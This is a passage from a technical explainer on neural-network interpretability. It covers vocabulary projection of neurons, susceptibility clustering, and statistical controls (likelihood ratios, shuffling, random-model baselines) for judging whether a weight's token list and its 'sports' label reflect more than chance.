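The score is 0 for words that occur independently. If two words each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.5%, the score is about 0.74. A topic's coherence is the average score over all its word pairs.

For each neuron, Lim and Lauw took the tokens at both ends of the projected list and kept those that are words in Wikipedia. They then grouped words with high pairwise scores and searched each group for the ten words with the highest coherence. One randomly chosen neuron in the smallest GPT-2 produced separate topics about markets ("wholesale", "price", "demand"), appearance ("pale", "black", "thin"), places and sport.

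These results are less impressive when compared with the random baseline. Neurons in the smallest GPT-2 had almost ten topics on average at the top end of their lists, but random collections of tokens had almost six. This is because the top end supplied about 480 words per neuron, and a search through hundreds of words will usually find ten that go together. The neurons' best topics had a higher average coherence, 0.218 compared with 0.145 for the random collections. So the lists contain real themes, but finding a sports topic in one of them is weak evidence unless its coherence is well above that of topics found in random words.

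### Recent methods that read neurons from their weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split neurons without using word statistics. They noticed that neurons with a single clear theme have unusually extreme scores for a few tokens and scores near the average for the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t}\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

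where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If one token in a thousand instead lies ten standard deviations out, kurtosis rises to about 11. In two models, the researchers compared neurons already known to have a single theme with random neurons from the same layers. The typical single-theme neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in one model and 95% in the other.

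Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

Here $U$ has a column for each token, so $vU$ is the list of scores. The first term favors vectors that give a few tokens extreme scores, and the second keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. After finding each vector, the method excludes the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all. It also has to exclude "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training, because their extreme vectors would otherwise steer the search toward them.

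Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the extreme tokens are related, so the results need a separate test. A language model wrote a description of each vector, then wrote texts that matched the description and texts that didn't. A description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts than on the others. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the descriptions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

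The researchers also tried a simpler method that takes the top tokens of the ordinary projection, hides them and takes the next ones. It did no better than chance, which counts against judging what activates a neuron from its top tokens alone. ROTATE had an advantage, because the language model that wrote its descriptions was given real passages along with the tokens. The researchers also chose layers where projection should work well. They compared ROTATE with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features did worse than ROTATE, although *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks ordinary MLP vectors slightly below sparse autoencoders.

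None of these lists covers tokens that reach a neuron from elsewhere in the text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out such lists for the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. An attention head computes a weighted average over the preceding tokens. The weights depend on a denominator that involves every token in the text, which normally makes it impossible to give each token a fixed contribution. Gibson found six heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they see. Their denominators stay fairly stable from one text to another, so Gibson measured them once, on a single calibration text, and treated them as constants. The six heads' input to a neuron $j$ then becomes a simple sum:

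$$\sum_i \mathrm{pos}_i \; c_j[x_i]$$

where $\mathrm{pos}_i$ depends only on the position of token $x_i$, and $c_j$ holds one number for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the tokens by $c_j$ shows which words push the neuron up or down when they occur anywhere in the preceding text.

For neuron 704, the top of the list includes "UK", "London", "BBC", "favour", "centre" and "behaviour", and the bottom includes "color", "center", "favorite", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". Seeing both ends makes it clear that the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English, whereas the top alone could pass for a list about Britain. The neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so the list can't be an accident of that text.

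Gibson found hundreds of such neurons. Across 1,000 web texts, the estimated input had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true input. The estimate was worse for texts, such as the Bible, that have an unusual share of very common words. It applies only to first-layer neurons at positions where the current token is "the", in a model that encodes positions by adding a vector to each token. Many newer models encode position by rotating vectors, which makes this kind of analysis much harder.

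### Where projection misleads

Projection assumes that vectors inside the model use the same coordinate system as the output. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption the method's main limitation. It is least reliable in early layers, where the residual stream may hold information, such as a token's position, in directions that the output matrix ignores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy, the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the token predictions from each translated layer and the model's final output. But a flexible enough translation could learn to compute part of the prediction itself, and the resulting tokens would then reveal less about the original vector.

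Normalisation causes a subtler problem. Most models rescale the residual stream before applying the output matrix. Dar's group omits this step, arguing that it changes a vector's size but not its direction. Dividing every coordinate by the same number preserves the order of the tokens, but normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can change the order. These factors are easy to build into the output matrix beforehand. The division is harder to account for because the divisor depends on everything else in the residual stream, so the same activation can have a large effect in one text and a small one in another. Geva's group repeated their analysis with normalisation included, and their findings held.

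Projection also follows only the direct path from a neuron to the output. Later layers receive the neuron's output and may amplify, reverse or otherwise change it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information a model uses downstream may not appear among the top tokens. Lim and Lauw tried to include the later layers by passing a neuron's vector through all of them before projecting it. For the smallest GPT-2, this reduced the average number of topics at the top end from almost ten to about seven. But these lists are artificial too, because the later layers never receive one neuron's vector in isolation when the model runs normally.

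A vector can affect a model even when its list of tokens is meaningless. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations, although projecting them doesn't reveal the right answers. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that projecting directions trained to pick out importance gave no meaningful tokens in any layer. In one of the lists, "Quin", "quin" and "quiv" have similar spellings, but other tokens, including "eness", "nae" and "enk", don't fit that pattern.

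Some residual-stream coordinates have a function that no theme would describe. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, one researcher found that coordinate 275 encoded uncertainty. When the residual stream pointed entirely along it, the model predicted each token roughly in proportion to how common it is, which is the best guess without any other information. Neurons could make a prediction more or less confident by changing this coordinate. Two other coordinates had related roles, one at the start of a document and one in the middle of words.

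The token list for such a coordinate runs from common tokens to rare ones, and every weight that reads the coordinate gets the same list. One of these weights might matter mainly in sports text because its neuron helps the model estimate how predictable a score is, but projection would show only "the", commas and full stops.

### Susceptibilities

Instead of reading the matrices, one can move the weights slightly and observe which predictions get worse together. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, do this for whole components of a model. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, they define the susceptibility as

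$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for all the model's weights, $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the penalty on this one token, and $L(w)$ is the average penalty over all text. The quantity $\phi_C(w)$ measures how much the average penalty rises when only the weights in $C$ differ from their trained values.

The covariance is taken over many altered versions of the model. A version with weights $w$ has a probability proportional to

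$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $w^*$ are the trained weights and $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The formula favours versions that still predict well and stay close to the original. To draw samples from it, the researchers take ordinary training steps, add random noise to each and pull the weights back towards $w^*$.

For example, suppose changes to one attention head raise the average penalty by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three versions of the model, and raise the penalty on "federer" in some sentence by 0, 0.1 and 0.2 more than the average. The covariance between the average increases and these extra increases is about 0.007, so the susceptibility is about −0.007. A negative value means that changes to the head that worsen predictions in general worsen this one even more. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility also estimates how the component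 would respond if the training data contained slightly more of this token in this context.

Gordon's group worked with Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and drew 60,000 token sequences from each of 13 kinds of text, including code, court opinions and mathematics problems. Each of the 780,000 sequences had a list of 32 susceptibilities, one per component. The researchers linked every sequence to the 45 others with the most similar lists, then searched this network and found 510 clusters, which are groups with many links inside and few leading out. A language model labelled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. Most clusters in a random sample of 30 had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

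The clusters group predictions, not just words. An asterisk falls into different clusters depending on whether it means multiplication or marks italics, and opening and closing quotation marks are in separate clusters. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. One cluster covers months and seasons, but many of the others concern grammar, punctuation or code rather than themes like sport and war.

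To see whether another method finds the same clusters, the researchers compared them with sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a larger model. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's tokens that they checked. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Most matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they weren't just active everywhere. However, the researchers searched almost 100,000 features, and some clusters consist of a single token, such as an opening bracket, which is easy to match.

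### Why susceptibilities form clusters

The theory behind the clusters starts from the text and not from the model. Imagine a table with a column for every context, a row for every possible next token, and the true probability of that token in each cell. A singular value decomposition of the table gives patterns, which the paper calls modes. A small case has three contexts that all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third with equal probability:

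$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the contexts are equally common, there are two modes. The first treats both continuations alike and applies to all three contexts. The second contrasts a capitalised word with a new line, and gives the contexts the values 1, −1 and 0 (up to scale). The third context's value is 0 because it doesn't favour either continuation.

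Gordon's group proves that a prediction's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to such patterns:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much context pattern $\alpha$ and continuation pattern $\beta$ account for $y$ following $x$, and depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the response of the model's components to that pair of patterns, and $\bar{\chi}$ is a constant that makes the average zero. Two predictions therefore have similar susceptibilities if they follow from their contexts for similar reasons. Predictions form a cluster if many of them share one dominant pattern and the model responds strongly to it.

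Predictions can also end up close together because the model hasn't learned the difference between them, and then the response to the pattern that separates them is near zero. A cluster may therefore reflect a distinction the model lacks. No one can compute the patterns for real text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. The theory therefore explains why clusters should form but doesn't identify the pattern behind any particular one.

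The earlier objection about tables of words and documents applies here too, because the clusters might mostly reflect regularities of the text. One control suggests the model's training matters. When the researchers replaced their sampling with plain random noise around the trained weights, the search found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. Clusters from Pythia-14M also held together when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities with larger models of up to 1.4 billion weights. New searches in those models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358.

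For the sports weight, the main obstacle is the size of the components. The paper describes them as attention heads, and a head in this model has about 16,000 weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also used attention heads, the 16 in an even smaller model. Pythia-14M has only 24 heads, but the count of 32 fits if the six MLP layers, the embedding matrix and the output matrix are components too. A cluster also comes from the responses of all 32 components together, so it doesn't belong to any one of them.

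The definition would allow a component to be a single weight. Each prediction would then have one number instead of 32, and ranking tokens by that number would give the weight its own list. But each weight would need its own estimate of $\phi_C$, and the Pythia-14M runs already took 16 GPUs and up to five days for 32 components.

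## Checking a token list and its label against chance

A list of related words can arise by accident, and so can a label that seems to fit it. Checking for this requires comparing the list with lists that chance alone would produce, and testing the label on text that wasn't used to write it. The four sports words are a good example because the 2023 post gives enough numbers to do most of the arithmetic.

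### How unusual is "slam"?

"Slam" makes up 0.000055 of the training text, and the sports weight's sample has about 43,000 tokens. A random draw of that many tokens would contain about 2.4 "slam"s on average, but the sample contains 24. When many independent tokens each have a tiny chance of being a particular word, the count follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean $\lambda$ of 2.36, the probability of 24 or more is

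$$P(X \ge 24) = \sum_{k=24}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-16}$$

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula assumes that every token is an independent draw, while occurrences of a word cluster within articles. An article about tennis may use "slam" dozens of times, while most articles never use it. The same passage can also be selected in several of the five epochs, since text that pushes hard on a weight in one epoch will often do so again in the next. Three passages that each contain "slam" twice would give 24 occurrences if all three were selected in four epochs.

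Suppose "slam" always occurs in clumps of eight like these. The sample should then contain about 0.3 clumps on average, but it contains three. The probability of three or more is 0.0034, or about one in 290. The count is still 24, but treating it as three independent events instead of 24 makes the probability more than 20 trillion times larger.

The clumps could be even bigger, because one long article about tennis could supply all four words. The list would then reflect that article rather than sport in general. "Federer" occurs roughly 375 times in a training text of 600 articles, presumably mostly in one or two of them. But "scoring" is more typical of football or basketball than of tennis, which suggests that several articles contributed. Anyone with the original record could easily test the one-article explanation by counting how many articles contain each word.

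### Better scores for individual words

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) explain in *Fightin' Words* why a minimum count, like the 20 occurrences in the 2023 rule, doesn't solve the problem of rare words. The most extreme ratios still tend to come from the rarest words that qualify. They cite a published list of the baby names that best signal highly educated parents. A name had to appear at least ten times to make the list, and they suspect that most of the listed names barely exceeded that. On the sports list, three of the four words have counts of 24, 23 and 22.

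Their own subject was the difference between Democratic and Republican speeches in the US Senate. On abortion, the odds of a Republican using the word "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, while for "baby" they were only 5.4 times, although "baby" obviously has more to do with how the parties differ. Monroe and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the odds ratio by its own uncertainty. For a word that occurs $y$ times among the $n$ tokens of a weight's sample and $Y$ times among the $N$ tokens of the training text, this gives

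$$\delta = \log\frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha_0-y-\alpha} - \log\frac{Y+\alpha}{N+\alpha_0-Y-\alpha}$$

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{Y+\alpha}}}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\alpha_0$ are the prior. They have the same effect as adding $\alpha_0$ tokens of imaginary text to each side, $\alpha$ of which are the word in question. If the imaginary text has the same word frequencies as ordinary text, it pulls every ratio towards 1, most strongly where there is little real data.

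Another option is a likelihood ratio. Dunning, in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, pointed out in 1993 that many statistical tests on text assume a bell curve, which is a bad approximation for rare words, and that likelihood ratios work well even with fairly small samples. If we treat the word's frequency in the training text as exactly known, the statistic for an observed count $O$ and an expected count $E$ is

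$$G^2 = 2\Big[O\ln\frac{O}{E} - (O-E)\Big]$$

Values above about 3.8 would occur by chance one time in twenty for a single word chosen in advance. These are the scores for the words in the post, without a prior ("gy" and "the" come from the larger sample of 81,000 tokens):

| Word | Count | Expected | Ratio | $z$ | $G^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| federer | 48 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 93 |
| slam | 24 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 68 |
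| finals | 23 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 51 |
| scoring | 22 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 45 |
| gy | 3 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 4.0 | 15 |
| the | 5,140 | 5,164 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Both scores put the sports words above "gy" and "the" without any minimum count, so the researchers could have avoided the thresholds that they tuned by hand. A prior worth 100,000 tokens lowers the ratio for "slam" from 10.2 to 3.8 and its $z$ to 6.4, while the $z$ for "gy" falls to 3.2. (For counts as small as three, Fisher's exact test is another option. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, compares it with likelihood ratios on word associations between languages.)

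However, both scores still treat tokens as independent. A $z$ of 10 for "slam" could come from only three passages, and so could the Poisson probability.

### Resampling articles and shuffling passages

A researcher can allow for bursts by treating the article as the unit of evidence. This means grouping the sample's passages by article, drawing the same number of articles at random with replacement, and recalculating the ratio for "slam". After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the ratios shows how much the result depends on particular articles. If a single article supplied every "slam", about 37% of the draws would miss it, giving a ratio of zero. If 15 articles supplied them, the ratio would stay well above 1 in nearly every draw.

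Resampling can't show whether there is anything special about this weight, because some passages may cause large changes across all weights. With 1,000 changes kept in each step, a passage that the model predicts badly could enter the samples of hundreds of weights. If text about sport tends to produce large gradients, sports words will be more common in most weights' samples than in the training text. The researchers' results suggest something like this may be happening, since "season" is among the words for at least four of their 23 successful columns, and two columns of the same matrix share "song", "united", "character" and "most".

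To see how often chance alone produces such a list, a researcher could shuffle the column of weights in the table of recorded changes and rebuild the word lists by the same rule. Each weight would still have as many passages as before, and each passage would still appear as many times, but any real connection between weights and passages would be gone. If the shuffled table often gave a weight four sports words, the original list would be very weak evidence that its weight encodes sports.

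Shuffling passages one at a time scatters an article's passages over many weights, so the shuffled lists lose the bursts that the real lists have, and the real lists look better than they should. It would be fairer to move all the passages that one article contributed to one weight as a block. A weight would then stand out only if its sample included several articles on the same subject.

### Searching 770,000 weights

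The recorded matrices have roughly 770,000 weights, based on the researchers' estimate that 1,000 changes are 0.13% of the total. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words, this makes about 22 billion pairs of a weight and a word. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for a search this large, multiplies each probability by the number of comparisons. The first probability for "slam" remains very small after this correction, since $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$ times 22 billion is about 0.000003. The probability that allows for clumps, 0.0034, is far too large to pass. If every word had that chance of looking this unusual, this weight alone would have about 96 such words. The assumption of independence therefore affects the result much more than the correction does.

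It also helps to estimate how many themed lists a search could find by luck. Suppose that chance fills every list with four unrelated words, and that a reader recognises 20 themes, such as sport, war and music, each covering 5% of the words that can get onto a list. This is generous to chance, since it leaves no word without a theme. The probability that all four words share a theme is

$$20 \times 0.05^4 = 0.000125$$

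Over 770,000 lists, this gives about 96 that look perfect. This count is very sensitive to theme size. With 20 themes of 2.5% each, it drops to 6.

In practice, far fewer weights could have had a list like this one. Keeping 1,000 changes in each of 14,640 steps gives 14.6 million changes, or an average of about 19 passages per weight. In a sample that small, hardly anything except "the", commas and full stops would occur 20 times. The sports weight had about 1,229 passages, and 14.6 million changes are enough for only about 12,000 weights to have that many. The table below gives the expected number of themed lists for both totals. Its last row assumes, as a guess, that one list in fifty draws its words from a single article.

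| How the list gets its theme | Chance per list | Among 770,000 | Among 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four unrelated words happen to share a theme | 0.0125% | 96 | 1.5 |
| At least three of the four do | 0.96% | 7,400 | 115 |
| One article supplies the words | 2% | 15,400 | 240 |

If the words in each list were independent, a strict reader would find one or two lists among the 12,000 that look meaningful by chance, so the sports list would be fairly impressive if the researchers had looked at only a few. There would be a hundred or more such lists if the reader were more relaxed, or if a modest number of the lists each drew their words from a single article. The post shows the list for one weight and doesn't give the number of lists the researchers looked at before choosing it.

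Counting the themed lists in a shuffled table would replace these guesses with a measurement. If readers found 300 themed lists in the real data and 240 in the shuffled data, about four fifths of the 300 would probably be due to chance.

Lim and Lauw searched for topics in token lists made by vocabulary projection and in random collections of tokens. GPT-2's neurons beat the random collections, but the results were weaker for LLaMA, a family of larger models from Meta. When they projected LLaMA's neurons directly to the output, each list gave about four topics, compared with almost five for random collections, and the best topics were about as coherent as the random ones. Lists that also took account of the later layers did better than chance. Lim and Lauw suggest that larger models may spread each subject over more neurons, that LLaMA may have learned subjects that their Wikipedia statistics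 don't cover, and that its vocabulary of word fragments makes words hard to recover.

### Finding the odd word out

People who know that a list is supposed to have a theme will often find one. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) introduced word intrusion, a test that doesn't ask people to name a theme. People see the five most probable words of a topic, along with a sixth that is improbable in that topic but common in another, and try to pick out the intruder. This is easy when the five words have a clear theme; otherwise people have to guess and are right about one time in six. In the experiments, topic models that were better at predicting new text sometimes had topics that made less sense to people.

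For the sports weight, a judge might see "slam", "parish", "finals", "federer" and "scoring" in random order, with "parish" as the intruder. The intruder should be about as common as the other words and similar in kind, or the judge can find it without noticing the theme. With one intruder in each of 100 five-word lists, a judge who guessed would find about 20. It is better to compare the judge's score with the score for shuffled lists, which may also be well above 20 if those lists contain words from the same article.

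Language models can now act as the judges, which makes it practical to test thousands of lists. Researchers have used intruder scores this way for larger parts of a model's parameters. Scoring how often the words occur together takes even less computation. The coherence score that Lim and Lauw use had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings by 40 people.

All of these methods measure whether the words belong together in ordinary language. A language model trained on text that mentions tennis will connect "slam" with "federer" whatever weight the list came from, so four words from one tennis article would pass easily.

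### Testing the label on passages

A coherent list still doesn't guarantee that the label describes the whole sample. The four sports words occur 117 times in total, so at most 117 of the 1,229 passages that moved the weight contain any of them, and more than 90% contain none. Some of the remaining passages may discuss sport using different words, but most could be unrelated to it.

To test the label, someone could divide the articles into two halves, write the label from one half and check it on the other. A judge given only the label and the passages in the second half would decide which of them are about sport. If sport passages are much more common among those that caused large changes than among the rest, the label has predicted something. The split should be between articles, because if passages from the same article fell in both halves, a chance pattern in the first could recur in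 the second.

If the sports weight passed this test and the shuffled control, we would know that its list is unusual and that the label "sports terms" fits it. We still wouldn't know what the weight does, or whether the trained model makes much use of it.

### Themes that change with the text

A label can also pass on new text from one source and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across this in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each collection. (Their neurons are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a special token at the start of the sentence, so they have more in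 common with coordinate 78 of the residual stream than with neuron 16.)

The top sentences for neuron 221 followed different patterns in different text collections. On Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events and began with a date, and in the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A label based only on the Quora data would have been clear and consistent but wrong for the other collections.

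The researchers then had two people look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random sample:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

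Random sentences seldom had these patterns, so the patterns were real. But random directions in activation space had them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a special unit. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a theme, and a different collection will have different sentences furthest along that direction. In the Quora collection, a few odd sentences accounted for much of the effect. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the effect remained when the researchers removed the most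 unusual 10% of sentences. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one found them at almost three times the rate of another.

A later paper, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), takes the result to mean that none of these themes reflects what a neuron encodes, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Bolukbasi's group also sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five groups, and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. In a single collection, it did for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs. It did in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would predict. Some associations therefore hold across all four kinds of text, although the great majority don't.

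*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than polysemantic neurons, and it draws each neuron's examples from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

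The 2023 model was trained only on Wikipedia. That's fine for the training claim, which is about Wikipedia text, but a label used as an input claim should also be tested on other kinds of writing, such as match reports and novels that use "slam" for doors.

### How accurate are GPT-4's labels?

In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the procedure. The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, and it wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

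In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each label, they first had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each into a sentence, and recorded whether the neuron was active on it. Then they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the label.

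On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fit its label, and the label covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels contained information. But GPT-4's own score didn't help identify the accurate labels, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1 in this group. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was not active on "Thursday" but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

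A label can have an excellent score and still be half wrong because of how the test excerpts were chosen. GPT-4's score used ten excerpts, five with high activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001". The mistake will show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of excerpts do, the probability is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

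If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the test would miss the label's mistake 99.5% of the time. Writing test sentences that contain "2001", as Huang and colleagues did, solves this problem. For the sports weight, this would mean testing passages about rowing, chess and cricket, as well as more passages about tennis.

OpenAI's team had claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang's group counted any activation above zero, so the label "weekdays" would do badly on their test if the neuron responded strongly to weekdays and weakly to many other things. Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't obvious whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

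### Labels for random models

A more basic control is to run the whole labelling procedure on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each normal model and three randomised versions. One had all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, another kept its trained embedding and output matrices but had the rest randomised, and the third was the model before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that it couldn't recognise any word.

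For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 random features from the text that activated them most. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for randomised models were surprisingly close to those for trained models in many settings, especially the larger ones. The scores for the control with inconsistent vectors were near chance.

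This is less mysterious than it sounds, because text has themes before any model reads it. If the input vector is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The result is still a sum of the same few features, but with new directions. A random network can therefore preserve the information that the current word is "federer" without having learned anything about tennis. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks can also make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the main result.

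The scores did not reflect one difference between the models. Features from randomised models mostly responded to one token or a handful, even in the later layers. Features from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A label such as "the word 'federer'" is therefore weaker evidence of learning than one that covers many different sports words.

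The result has limits. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues had found that the same kind of score separated a trained one-layer model from a random one quite well, and Heap's group saw a clearer gap in their smaller models. Heap's group tested only one family of models, with one language model as judge. They also say that sparse autoencoders may well find real features in trained models, but that the average score can't prove it.

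In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2, using a model with about two billion weights. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 features from up to 15 passages, then used it to sort 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. It sorted correctly 90% of the time for the normal autoencoder, and 87 or 88% of the time for one whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. One of the partly random features had a label about future events and deadlines, which sounds like something a model would have to learn.

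This baseline is only partly random, though. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which allows a learned part up to three quarters as long as the random part. The autoencoder could also learn when each feature should be active. In a stricter version, the researchers kept the weights that determine when a feature responds fixed at their random values, and only about 30% of features scored above 70%, where guessing gives 50%. So a fully random response does make most labels worse. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They think a method that clearly beat their baselines would give stronger evidence that it had found real features.

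They also mention that with tens of thousands of features to search, some will match almost any subject by luck. When the researchers picked the single best feature for telling apart subjects such as news topics or programming languages, an autoencoder with completely random directions and a normal autoencoder were both right 70% of the time in one setting.

The 2023 experiment had no random model for comparison, but one would be simple to add. Someone could run the same Wikipedia passages through the three-layer model at its random starting weights, record the gradients without applying them, and build the word lists by the same rule. If this frozen model gave as many lists about sport and war as the real training run did, the articles and the random starting weights would be enough to explain the themes, without any learning.

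## Explaining how training could have produced the cluster

If the checks show that the sports words are unlikely to be due to chance, there should be a reason why text about sport changed this weight more than other text did. Researchers can derive a possible reason from the update rule, and the calculation is short for a single weight. But several other causes would produce the same list of words, so researchers also have to test the explanation, ideally by retraining the model on different data.

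### The update of a single weight

The gradient for the sports weight, given earlier, adds up the input $x_{k,78}$ times the error $\delta_{k,16}$ over all positions $k$. The input appears in it because raising the weight slightly raises the total input of neuron 16 by that amount times $x_{k,78}$, and the error is the rate at which the loss then changes. A passage therefore changes the weight by

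$$\Delta w = -\alpha \sum_k \delta_{k,16}\,x_{k,78}$$

The input $x_{k,78}$ depends only on the text up to position $k$, while the error also depends on what comes next. For a neuron in the last layer, if we leave out normalisation, the error is

$$\delta_{k,i} = \frac{\phi'(z_{k,i})}{700}\Big(\sum_t p_k[t]\,r_i[t] \;-\; r_i[y_k]\Big)$$

Here $y_k$ is the token that came next, $p_k[t]$ is the probability the model gave token $t$, and $r_i[t]$ is the neuron's score for $t$ under vocabulary projection. The slope $\phi'$ at the neuron's total input $z_{k,i}$ is 1 for an active ReLU neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The number of predictions in a batch is 700. The error is negative if the actual next token's score is higher than the average score weighted by the model's probabilities. In that case, more activation from this neuron would have improved the prediction.

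Suppose neuron 16 is active, its score for "slam" is 1.1, and the average score of the predicted tokens is 0.4. If the next word is "slam", the error is −0.7 divided by 700, or −0.001. With the 2023 learning rate of 5 and an input of 2.0, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w = -5 \times (-0.001) \times 2.0 = +0.01$$

The five sample rows printed in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* list changes of 0.006 to 0.023 in size, so one badly predicted word could account for a change like these. An input of 0.1 would have moved the weight by only 0.0005. For comparison, the researchers capped the length of the gradient at 0.5, which limits each step to a length of 2.5. A step of that length, spread evenly over 12.2 million weights, would change each one by about 0.0007.

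The direction of the change depends on both signs:

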